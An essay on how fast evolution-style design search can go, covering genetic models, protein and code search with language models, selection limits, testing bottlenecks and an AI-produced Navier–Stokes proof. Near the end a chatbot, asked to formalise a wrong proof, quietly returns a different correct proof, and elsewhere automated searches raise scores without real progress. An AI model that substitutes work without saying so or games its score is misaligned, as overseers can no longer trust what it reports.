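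Wilf and Ewens (2010) use this contrast in *There's plenty of time for evolution* to answer the objection that evolution has not had enough time. They represent a genome as a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Guessing the whole word at once takes about K^L rounds. If correct letters stay fixed, each round leaves on average (K − 1)/K of the remaining letters wrong. The number of errors therefore shrinks exponentially, and the search takes only about K ln L rounds.

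Their example has 20,000 genes and K = 40, which gives 10^32,041 possible words (they print 10^34,040, apparently a slip). Finding the right one takes about 414 rounds by their full formula, or 390 by the shortened version in their text.

These numbers depend on the strong assumption that each letter is right or wrong regardless of the others, and that selection keeps every right one. Real genes interact, so a change that helps in one genome may do nothing or do harm in another. Arthur calculated the opposite extreme, where the letters must become correct in one fixed order. He compares it to a word puzzle in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time and every intermediate step has to be a real word.

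| What counts as progress | Rounds for the 23-letter lock | Rounds for 20,000 genes, K = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the complete answer | 3.5 × 10^32 | 10^32,041 |
| The next correct letter in a fixed order | 576 | 780,001 |
| Any correct letter | about 96 | about 414 |

Without independence, the genome search is nearly 1,900 times slower, though still far faster than blind guessing. Evolution remains plausible at that speed, but a timetable that assumed independence would be far too short. If a cycle takes a day, the search takes a little over a year with independence (414 rounds) and more than 2,000 years without it (780,001 rounds).

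Even in biology, 414 rounds is far too low an estimate of the time needed. Wilf and Ewens chose K = 40 by assuming that a population with a million births a year produces 250 new mutations in each gene annually, of which one in 10,000 is favourable. Each round is therefore one year, and the population in their model would replace all 20,000 genes in about four centuries. But the model leaves out the time a favourable mutation takes to spread. Desai and Fisher estimate that a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage needs around 900 generations to take over a population of a million.

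Some searches do not reward partial progress. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis et al., 2014) examines how long evolution takes to find a new biological function under this condition. In the paper's basic model, a sequence works if it is similar enough to an ideal sequence. All other sequences are equally bad, so selection does not favor one over another.

Two random DNA sequences differ in about three-quarters of their positions, because DNA has four letters. A sequence closer to the target than this tends to drift away, since more changes lead away from the target than towards it. Unless the target region is broad enough to include fairly typical random sequences, the expected search time grows exponentially with sequence length, even if the search starts only a few steps outside the region.

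When searchers start far from their target, the search can take exponential time, and the number of parallel searchers must then grow exponentially to compensate. Recombining sequences speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to their length, which is also far too little.

The search becomes manageable if it starts a small, fixed number of changes from the target and can repeatedly restart from there. The time it needs is then polynomial, growing only as a fixed power of the sequence's length. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and suggest that gene duplication could supply the restarts. For example, suppose a sequence of 1,000 letters is two changes from a working one. Each step changes one letter, with 3,000 possible results, so about one attempt in 4.5 million makes the right changes in its first two steps. Guessing all 1,000 letters at once would take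 about 10^602 attempts.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke objected that the exponential result follows from assuming flat terrain. He also objected that the proposed solution amounts to saying evolution succeeds where conditions let it succeed. He argued that only evidence can show what real terrain is like, and cited an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees.

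That seems right about biology, but the conditions are still useful for thinking about design, because engineers can choose where they start and what they reward. Lenski's experiment contains both kinds of terrain. All nine populations in the later measurements kept getting fitter on their usual sugar, but only one of the twelve evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in their flasks all along.

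Choosing what to reward can take most of the effort. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, asked why programs that imitate mutation and selection had played only a modest role in engineering after thirty years. If such a program is meant to design a camera, a test of only whether the finished object takes photographs gives no guidance until the end. To guide the search, an engineer has to reward a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a sensible order, which means supplying much of the design. Toffoli thought nature avoids this problem because it has no fixed target. Trees grow taller because other trees do, so the height a tree needs rises at a pace the species can match.

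### Language models as a source of mutations

Knowledge can also be built into the changes themselves. A language model trained on a large amount of code can propose an edit that a programmer might have made, so it is a source of directed variation. It also resembles a regeneration process, because each new sample starts afresh from somewhere near what people already know works.

In the OpenAI paper *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) compared conventional random edits with mutations made by a language model trained on records of how programmers had changed their code. They planted between one and five bugs in a short program and counted how often a single mutation repaired all of them. The success rate of the random edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none succeeded at five bugs. The language model's success rate fell much more slowly.

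The program works only when five repairs are all correct, and partial repairs give no sign of progress. Random edits are very unlikely to make all five at once, because the probability is the product of five small ones, but a model that can identify the program's purpose can make them together. The program was a standard exercise, though, so the model's training data may have included many correct versions of it. In a second test, the model's edits produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots, which its original training had not included.

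In 2023 Google DeepMind applied the method to open mathematical problems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, describes FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites the best programs found so far and a computer scores the results. One problem asks for the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. The improvement is only 3 per cent, but there was no known set of that size to copy, so the result is evidence that directed variation can extend human knowledge as well as repeat it.

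FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from its language model. Its successor AlphaEvolve needed thousands, according to DeepMind's 2025 description. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reported that its system beat the best known packing of 26 circles in a square after 150 samples.

The drop from a million to 150 overstates the progress, because the problems differ and packing circles may be easier. A count from one successful run also leaves out any failed runs. All three systems use language models, so comparing them provides no direct evidence about random mutation.

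In a more direct comparison, *Efficient Evolutionary Search Over Chemical Space with Large Language Models* (Wang, Skreta and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random edits in an existing genetic algorithm for designing molecules with proposals from language models. The new version generally found better molecules and needed fewer evaluations to reach a given quality. This is good evidence that better-aimed changes make a search more efficient, although the reduction in evaluations varied with the task and the model.

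A search that tries fewer changes can still use more computation. Producing a random mutation takes almost none. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each word fragment it writes, so a proposal 1,000 fragments long takes roughly 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A programmer might do better to try a billion random edits if each test takes a millisecond, but a well-aimed proposal is worth the extra computation if each test takes a day in a laboratory.

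Better aim also matters most when candidates are scarce. In the large bacterial population above, ten times as many helpful mutations made evolution only 2.7 times faster. Suppose a laboratory can test only 50 candidates per cycle and one in 500 changes helps. It finds a useful change about once every ten cycles. If better aim raises the share to one in 50, it finds about one per cycle, which is nearly the full tenfold benefit. This benefit is limited because a model's proposals tend to resemble its training data, and 50 versions of the same idea amount to fewer than 50 distinct candidates.

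### Did ESM3 simulate 500 million years of evolution?

The most famous claim about compressed evolution comes from protein design. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a model called ESM3 to design a new version of green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes some jellyfish glow. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on billions of natural proteins.

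The researchers gave ESM3 the few amino acids that produce the glow, along with part of the shape around them, and had it fill in the rest. It generated tens of thousands of candidates, and they made and tested 88 of them in the first round. One that was unusually different from any known protein glowed, but it was about 50 times dimmer than ordinary GFP and took a week to develop its colour. They then had ESM3 improve on that design and tested a second plate of candidates. The best, esmGFP, was about as bright as natural GFPs.

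The figure of 500 million years is based on how much esmGFP's sequence differs from that of the closest known fluorescent protein. They differ at 96 of 229 positions, which makes them 58 per cent identical. The researchers estimated how quickly such proteins diverge by comparing fluorescent proteins from corals and their relatives, using published estimates of when the species split. At that rate, two natural proteins would need more than 500 million years to become this different.

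ESM3's changes were impressively well aimed. *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein* (Sarkisyan et al., 2016) found that half of the GFP variants with just four mutations no longer glowed at all. If every four further mutations halved the survivors again, about one protein in 17 million would still glow after 96 random changes, and the real odds are probably much worse because damage tends to compound. ESM3 found a glowing protein that many changes away with fewer than 200 laboratory tests. It had a large head start, because it had learned which changes proteins tolerate from billions of examples that evolution had already tested.

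However, the distance between two sequences measures difference, which builds up whether or not anything improves. Natural GFPs drifted apart over hundreds of millions of years while continuing to glow, because many mutations have little effect and selection removed most of those that spoiled the colour. Those years were not a search for esmGFP. Similarly, in Sprouffske and colleagues' bacteria, the strain with the highest mutation rate accumulated 85 times as many common mutations as the strain with the lowest, but ended up no fitter.

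esmGFP only glows green, about as brightly as existing proteins, so the 500 million years correspond to almost no gain in ability.

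## Selection: how much one round of choosing can gain

Making new versions improves a design only if the better ones become the basis for the next round. Breeders have selected the parents of crops and livestock for thousands of years, and twentieth-century geneticists derived a formula for the gain to expect from each round. The formula also applies to engineering if a few of its terms are redefined.

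### The breeder's equation

Suppose the ears of maize in a field average 10 per cent protein, and a breeder plants seed only from ears that average 12 per cent. The next crop will usually average less than 12, because some of the chosen ears were rich in protein only thanks to good soil. The breeder's equation predicts the change:

R = h² × S

- S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole population's. Here it is 2 points.
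- h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects simply add up, which is the part that offspring reliably inherit.
- R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves.

If the heritability is 0.4, the next crop should average 10.8 per cent.

In a design process, the parents are the versions that a team keeps developing, and heritability is the share of a score difference that is real and carries over to the next version. A lead that comes from a lucky test run isn't real. A real lead may also fail to carry over, as when a carefully written prompt improves one model's answers but does nothing for its successor's.

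### Keeping the best of n

Engineers can keep only the best candidate and copy it, whereas a breeder needs many parents. If the candidates' quality is normally distributed, the best one's expected lead over the average depends only on the number of candidates and how much their quality varies. The table gives this lead in standard deviations of real quality. About two-thirds of candidates lie within one standard deviation of the average.

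| Candidates | Expected gain with perfectly reliable scores | Expected gain with reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 |

Going from 100 candidates to a million takes 10,000 times as many tests and doesn't quite double the gain.

In the last column, random errors in the test vary as much as real quality does, so on average only half of any lead is real. The errors also spread the scores out, so the best of 100 candidates appears to lead by 3.55 standard deviations, of which 1.77 are real. Halving the reliability in this way reduces the gain by 29 per cent, and a team would need to test roughly 3,000 candidates to match the gain from 100 reliable scores. If the spread of scores stays the same instead, because half of the variation that looked real was error, the gain falls by 50 per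 cent.

Several small rounds of selection can gain more than one very large round. Choosing the better of two candidates nine times in a row gains 5.1 standard deviations from 18 tests, slightly more than choosing once from a million. This assumes that the scores are reliable and that each round starts from the last winner, with new candidates that vary as much as before. It also takes nine cycles, so a team whose cycles last months might still prefer to test many candidates at once.

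The quality of real candidates may not follow a normal distribution. Choosing from a large pool gains more than the table suggests if a few rare designs are vastly better than the rest, and less if no design can be much better than average without a new idea.

### When the average rises

The Price equation, named after George Price, is more general than the breeder's equation. It splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

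change in average = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

The effect of selection is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other part covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring, including change from mutation, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

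If the trait is fitness itself and all offspring are exact copies, only selection changes the mean, and mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness can't fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Suppose half of the designs in a population leave one copy each and half leave three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises by 0.5 in the first round. Selection has then reduced the variance to 0.75 and raised the mean to 2.5, so the next round adds only 0.3. The mean can never exceed 3, the fitness of the best design already present.

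When offspring differ from their parents, mean fitness rises only if selection adds more than the changes take away. If redesigning the programs in this example lowered their fitness by 0.6 on average, the mean would fall from 2 to 1.9, even though selection still added 0.5. Harris points out that self-designing AI systems are very far from the conditions of Fisher's theorem, because one round of redesign can change them so much.

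However, if engineers usually know what they are doing, their changes raise the mean even without selection, which random mutation almost never does.

The design with the highest score may also produce poor descendants. In a standard biological model that Harris reviews, a less fit type can displace a fitter one if most mutants of the fitter type fail and most mutants of the less fit type survive. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Harris therefore measures an AI program's long-run success by its lineage exponent, which describes how fast its descendants multiply over many generations. A program that breaks whenever anyone edits it could have a high score but a low lineage exponent.

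### Speed limits on natural selection

In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that selection can replace only a limited number of genes at a time. For a new variant of a gene to take over a population (a substitution), individuals with the old variant must die early or have fewer offspring. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) retrace his calculation in *Substitution load revisited*. Haldane estimated that one substitution requires deaths or missing births totalling about 30 times the population size. The strength of the variant's advantage barely affects this total, because a variant with a weaker advantage causes fewer of these losses per generation but takes longer to spread. He guessed that most species could sustain a selection intensity of about 10 per cent a generation, which gives 30 / 0.1 = 300 generations per substitution.

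The geneticist Warren Ewens objected that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every helpful variant, and such an individual probably doesn't exist. In a population of a million, the fittest individual is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, for the same reason as in the best-of-n table. With this individual as the comparison, Ewens's method gives about 20 generations per substitution if each variant has a 1 per cent advantage.

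Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the ideal individual by counting spare offspring. Their minimum spacing between substitutions, in generations, is

n = −ln(p₀) / ln(k)

where p₀ is the share of the population that has the variant at the start, and k is the number of offspring per adult that would survive if selection removed none. Haldane's assumptions correspond to p₀ = 1 in 10,000 and k = 1.1.

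| Calculation | Generations per substitution | Substitutions in the 280,000 generations since the chimpanzee split |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 300 | 930 |
| Nei and Felsenstein, with Haldane's 10 per cent | 97 | 2,900 |
| Ewens, with a 1 per cent advantage per variant | 20 | 14,000 |

The 10 per cent was a guess, and the estimate of 300 generations depends heavily on it. With k = 2, Nei and Felsenstein's formula gives only 13 generations. Matheson and colleagues checked the guess against records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight sets of conditions. In every set, far more than 10 per cent of deaths contributed to adaptation. The conditions weren't natural, so the result doesn't set a limit for wild plants, but it does undermine 300 generations as a general rule.

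Other researchers have tried to estimate the most information that selection can add to a genome. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which is three bits. Yudkowsky used this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he argued that a mammal species can gain at most about one bit per generation in total across all its genes.

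The physicist David MacKay found that a population can gain more information from each generation of selection if it reproduces sexually. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), he modelled a genome with G positions, each either right or wrong, and defined fitness as the number of right ones. The fitter half of the offspring survive each generation. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

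When parents shuffle their genes, the number of right positions in a genome of length G varies among their offspring with a standard deviation of up to √G / 2. Keeping the better half of a normal distribution raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, so by the breeder's equation, selection can add up to about 0.4 √G right positions per generation. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is up to about 4,000.

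Yudkowsky encountered this effect. He had calculated that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA against copying errors, but his simulation of a sexual population didn't match, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the maintainable amount scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's model predicts the same relationship. In a genome of G positions with a mutation rate of m per position, mutations damage about mG positions each generation and selection can restore about √G, so the two balance when G is about 1/m².

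The √G result assumes that each correct position adds the same fitness regardless of the others. Real genes interact, so few populations are likely to come close to it. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection moves a population from where it would have been without selection. The bound is proportional to the population size and to how much fitness varies. For an effective population of 10,000 with fairly modest variation in fitness, it is 600 bits per generation. That rate could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because selection only approaches the bound when it acts weakly on each gene.

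Over the 280,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, one bit per generation adds up to 35 kilobytes, while 600 bits per generation adds up to 21 megabytes. The two calculations define information differently, but their results are still too far apart to establish how much selection a design process would have to match.

### What engineers can avoid

Haldane's limit barely constrains software because programs are so easy to copy. If a team can make 10,000 copies of a program at once, then k is 10,000, and under Nei and Felsenstein's formula a variant that starts as 1 in 10,000 can take over in a single cycle.

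Merging designs avoids the one-bit limit on asexual populations. It can also work better than sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes at random and breaks up good combinations as well as making them. Engineers can take parts from any number of designs and keep a combination that works.

Choosing deliberately also makes each rejection more effective. The biologist John Maynard Smith showed that selection can replace genes much faster if the worst half of a population always dies, because each death then tends to remove several inferior variants at once. A team can select this way by ranking its candidates and discarding the worst.

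Picking one of n candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits of information, which is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. But engineers can learn much more from a test than which candidate won. When a program crashes, an error message may identify the faulty line, so they know where to make the next change. An animal's death doesn't direct later mutations toward the fault that killed it, so the information limits on natural selection don't apply when engineers also study why candidates fail.

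### Maize and phages

The Illinois maize experiment shows how far simple selection can go. C. G. Hopkins began it in 1896 by breeding separate lines from the ears with the most and the least protein, and his successors have continued it for more than a century. They also bred lines for high and low oil. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations, at one generation a year.

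| Trait | Starting population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The high-protein line improved at an almost constant rate. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that protein rose from 10.9 to 14.83 per cent in the first 17 years, or 0.23 points a year. The later rise to 32 per cent averaged about 0.21 points a year. The gains in Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, shrank over time. The low-oil and low-protein lines did stop falling, because oil can't drop below zero and a seed needs some protein to live.

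The breeders added no outside maize, so all of the variation had to come from the original plants and any new mutations. The original plants evidently had a lot of it. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Selection takes much longer to use up many small differences than a few large ones. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* describes how the low lines responded quickly when breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, so those lines had kept plenty of variation too.

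Protein in the high line rose by a factor of 2.9 in a century, a rate of more than 10,000 darwins. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed in 1983 that evolution generally looks much faster when measured over short periods than over long ones, partly because natural change often reverses, so this rate should not be read as a compression factor of 10,000. The breeders also improved only what they selected for, which was the amount of protein. Most of the extra protein contains very little lysine, the nutrient that maize feed most needs.

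Selection in the laboratory can be far quicker. *A system for the continuous directed evolution of biomolecules* (Esvelt, Carlson and Liu, 2011) introduced phage-assisted continuous evolution, in which a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, carries the gene that researchers want to improve. The researchers remove a gene that the phage needs to make infectious offspring and put it in the bacteria, where it switches on only if the evolving gene does its job. Phages carrying better versions of the evolving gene therefore produce more infectious offspring.

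Fresh bacteria flow steadily through the vessel and wash out any phage that reproduces too slowly. The bacteria raise the phages' mutation rate and leave before they can evolve much themselves. No one has to select the best phages or start the next round.

In one experiment, the system completed 200 rounds in eight days, about one an hour. The Illinois breeders would need 200 years to complete as many. The researchers evolved an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA so that it would start copying at different DNA signals. In two of three cases, the starting enzyme had no detectable activity of the kind needed, but variants that had it emerged within a week. In all three cases, the evolved enzymes' activity was comparable to or better than that of the natural enzyme on its usual signal.

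This is a clear case of people compressing evolution, mostly by shortening the cycle. The method works only when researchers can link the desired function to a phage's survival within about an hour. Nobody knows how to do that for most of the abilities people want from AI, or even for most properties of a medicine.

### Losing diversity

Harsher selection increases the gain per round but can lower the total gain, because with few parents, helpful variants disappear by chance before selection can spread them. Alan Robertson's *A Theory of Limits in Artificial Selection* (1960) calculated this trade-off. If no new mutations arise and many genes each have small effects, the most a population can eventually gain is proportional to the number of parents kept per generation times the strength of selection. Suppose a breeder measures 100 animals each generation. Keeping the best 10 gives a selection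 differential of about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for keeping the best 50. Keeping 10 therefore produces gains more than twice as fast at first but less than half the total gain in the end (10 × 1.75 = 17.5, compared with 50 × 0.8 = 40).

Hledík and colleagues note that the same applies to genetic algorithms. A population that descends from a few early winners soon consists of near-copies, a problem programmers call premature convergence. It may then be stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist.

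Dickinson, Leconte and colleagues (2013) saw something similar with phages in *Experimental interrogation of the path dependence and stochasticity of protein evolution*. They evolved the same enzyme towards one final task through two different intermediate tasks. The two routes led to different solutions, which differed in activity and in how much further they could improve. Mutations that had helped earlier kept some populations from reaching solutions that others found, and more rounds of the same selection wouldn't necessarily have got them there.

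Engineers can add new variation whenever they like, so Robertson's limit doesn't strictly apply to them. They can still get stuck if every new candidate is a small edit of the current best. One remedy is to reward designs for being different. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze, because the robots crowded into dead ends near the exit. When they ignored the exit and selected robots for ending up in new places, 39 of 40 runs solved it.

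Ignoring the goal makes less sense when there are countless useless ways to be different, so quality-diversity methods reward both novelty and performance. The best known, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), sorts designs into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best design in each. A new design competes only with the one already in its cell, so a promising but mediocre type can survive long enough to improve. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used MAP-Elites to build an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. When they damaged the robot, it used the archive to find a working gait in under two minutes.

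Searches that use language models have adopted similar methods. FunSearch keeps its programs on separate "islands" that evolve independently, and periodically replaces the worst half of the islands with programs from the others. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), edits its own code and saves working versions in an archive, where any of them can later become a parent. Some ancestors of its best version scored worse than their parents, so a search that always continued only from the top scorer would have lost that line.

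All of this requires extra tests, because much of the effort goes into designs that are not currently the best. Cully and colleagues needed tens of millions of simulated trials to fill their archive of gaits. That is practical when a computer can run a trial in a fraction of a second, but at one trial a day it would take tens of thousands of years.

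## Evaluation: how fast and how accurately candidates can be tested

Few engineers can test candidates as quickly as Cully and colleagues did in simulation. However quickly AI can propose and build a change, each design cycle takes at least as long as the test.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect, because the other parts take as long as before. For a design cycle in which only the testing stays slow, his law becomes

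speed-up = 1 / (t + (1 − t) / s)

- t is the share of the original cycle that testing takes.
- s is how many times faster proposing and building have become.

If testing takes 80 per cent of a cycle and design takes the rest, making design ten times faster speeds up the cycle by a factor of 1.22. If design took no time, the factor would be 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

Testing that takes up little of a design cycle can end up taking most of it when the other steps get faster. Suppose testing takes 10 per cent of a cycle and everything else becomes 50 times faster. The whole cycle becomes 8.5 times faster, and testing now takes 85 per cent of it. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because the company's AI model, Claude, wrote it.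 People still had to review the code, and their reviews became the bottleneck.

Amdahl's law limits how short a cycle can get, but not how much each cycle achieves. If an AI system makes design instant and doubles the gain per cycle, a team that spends 80 per cent of its time testing progresses 2.5 times as fast. Teams can also start the next cycle before the last test has finished. That keeps the designers busy, but some of their work will be wasted if the test result is bad.

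### Parallel and sequential tests

A team with enough computers can test a thousand candidates in the time it takes to test one by running the tests in parallel. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that every test in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, has a fixed time budget, so the total computing time still rises in proportion to the number of candidates.

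Running more tests in parallel adds candidates to a cycle, but this raises the gain only modestly, as the best-of-n table showed. Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's winner, so the time taken by sequential tests determines how many cycles fit into a year.

In the earlier example, human evolution since the chimpanzee split takes 280 cycles if each is worth 1,000 generations. The table below applies some real test durations to those cycles. It excludes design and building time, except where the test itself consists of training a model or writing out a proof.

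| Evaluator | Example | Time for one test | Time for 280 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution | One simulated walk by a robot | under 1 second | under 5 minutes |
| Small training run | A language model comparable to GPT-2 | 3 minutes | 14 hours |
| Proof checking | Putting a long proof into code and checking it | 17 hours | 6.5 months |
| Laboratory experiment | Waiting for a new protein to develop its colour | 1 week | 5.4 years |
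| Frontier training run | Meta's Llama 3.1 | at least 54 days | at least 41 years |
| Field trial | One generation of Illinois maize | 1 year | 280 years |
| Long-term effects in the world | What a drug does over 20 years of use | 20 years | 5,600 years |

The figure for small training runs comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which competitors cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2-level performance on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to under three. GPT-2 was OpenAI's leading model in 2019, so testing an idea at a given scale can become much faster. But the models developers most want to improve keep getting larger.

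Laboratory experiments vary the most. Esvelt's phages completed a round in about an hour, while some animal experiments take years. For the tests at the bottom of the table, more intelligence may not help much. Anthropic points out that intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward a constitutionally scheduled election.

The 41-year figure for frontier training is probably too pessimistic, because developers can test a model before its training run finishes. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026, set it to work on unsolved mathematical problems four days later, and switched to a further trained version partway through that work. Testing during a run works for changes that a developer can make during training, but a new architecture usually needs a new run.

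### AlphaEvolve

Computer programs are among the easiest designs to test, since another program can run them and score them. AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, relies on this. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that it can't modify. It then repeats three steps:

1. Language models read the description and some of the best programs so far, and propose changes to the code.
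2. The scoring function runs each new program and gives it a score.
3. AlphaEvolve picks some of the higher-scoring programs as parents for the next round.

FunSearch needed tests that took no more than about 20 minutes on one processor. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025), AlphaEvolve can run tests for hours on many chips at once, so it can work on problems whose solutions take longer to test. It still works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

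Google DeepMind (2025) tested the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, according to Google Cloud.

AlphaEvolve also sped up one part of the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent. In an example of Amdahl's law, this shortened training as a whole by only 1 per cent, because that part had taken up about a twentieth of the time. Finding such an improvement took days of automated experiments, compared with weeks of expert effort. This is a useful speedup of perhaps ten times, but the claim about evolution requires a speedup of millions of times.

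A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had made Google's Spanner database write 20 per cent less extra data to storage and had helped to reduce the storage space software takes up by nearly 9 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and has reason to publicise its best results, so these probably aren't typical.

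Claude has made larger gains on a similar kind of task. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times figure as a speed-up for real training. The result is still strong evidence that AI can improve a design very quickly when it can repeatedly run the test itself against a goal that someone else has fixed.

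Researchers can also get more tests out of each proposal. In some experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for solutions, instead of evolving the solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time to find the best mathematical construction it could. One proposal from a language model could therefore lead to a great many trials, each using much less compute than the proposal itself.

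Writing the scoring function is still slow, and people often have to do it more than once. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, observes that many details of an experiment become clear only after it has started. The process can also get stuck in loops where the score rises slightly by chance without any real progress. Someone has to notice this, work out what the score fails to measure, and start again. Each round of human revision takes hours or days, even when an automatic round takes seconds.

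*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) extends AlphaEvolve with a search of outside research to help with the proposals. It too focuses on algorithms, which are hard to discover but usually quick to test, unlike candidates in an automated laboratory.

### The Navier–Stokes run

Mathematicians have an unusually reliable test. They can write a proof in a programming language called Lean, and software checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Writing the code used to be the hard part.

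For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they do, if a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September. Nearly 100 of them solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. Groups of agents tried different approaches, and OpenAI used its Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that eventually succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating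 the proof into Lean and checking it.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent a century. The formal check took 16 per cent of the 105-hour run, so an infinitely fast search could have made the whole run about six times faster. For a team that spends 80 per cent of its time testing, the same change would make the work at most 1.25 times faster.

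The check was also fast. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), Cook estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to put the proof into Lean by hand, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person.

But OpenAI mentions Lean only at the end. For most of the 88 hours, the agents and Codex seem to have judged for themselves which partial results were worth pursuing. The run is therefore evidence about AI judgement as well as about automatic checking.

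It would be misleading to divide 90 years by 88 hours and report a compression factor of about 9,000. The agents could read what mathematicians had already worked out, and mathematicians were close to a solution themselves. Martin Hairer, who works on related equations, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this to be the next famous problem to be solved.

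### What independent checks have found

The Lean code compiles, which means that Lean accepts every step. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that on this basis the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. But Lean checks only that the code proves the statement in the file, not that this statement is the problem people wanted to solve. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement, as of 20 September, that anyone outside OpenAI had audited the code's assumptions and confirmed that its statements matched the official problem.

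*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the 166-page written proof differs from the Lean proof. One step in the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of its input, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another step, the two proofs reach different bounds by different arguments. The successful Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written proof is right.

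In a much simpler example of this, they gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, along with a "proof" that factorised it wrongly, and asked for the argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

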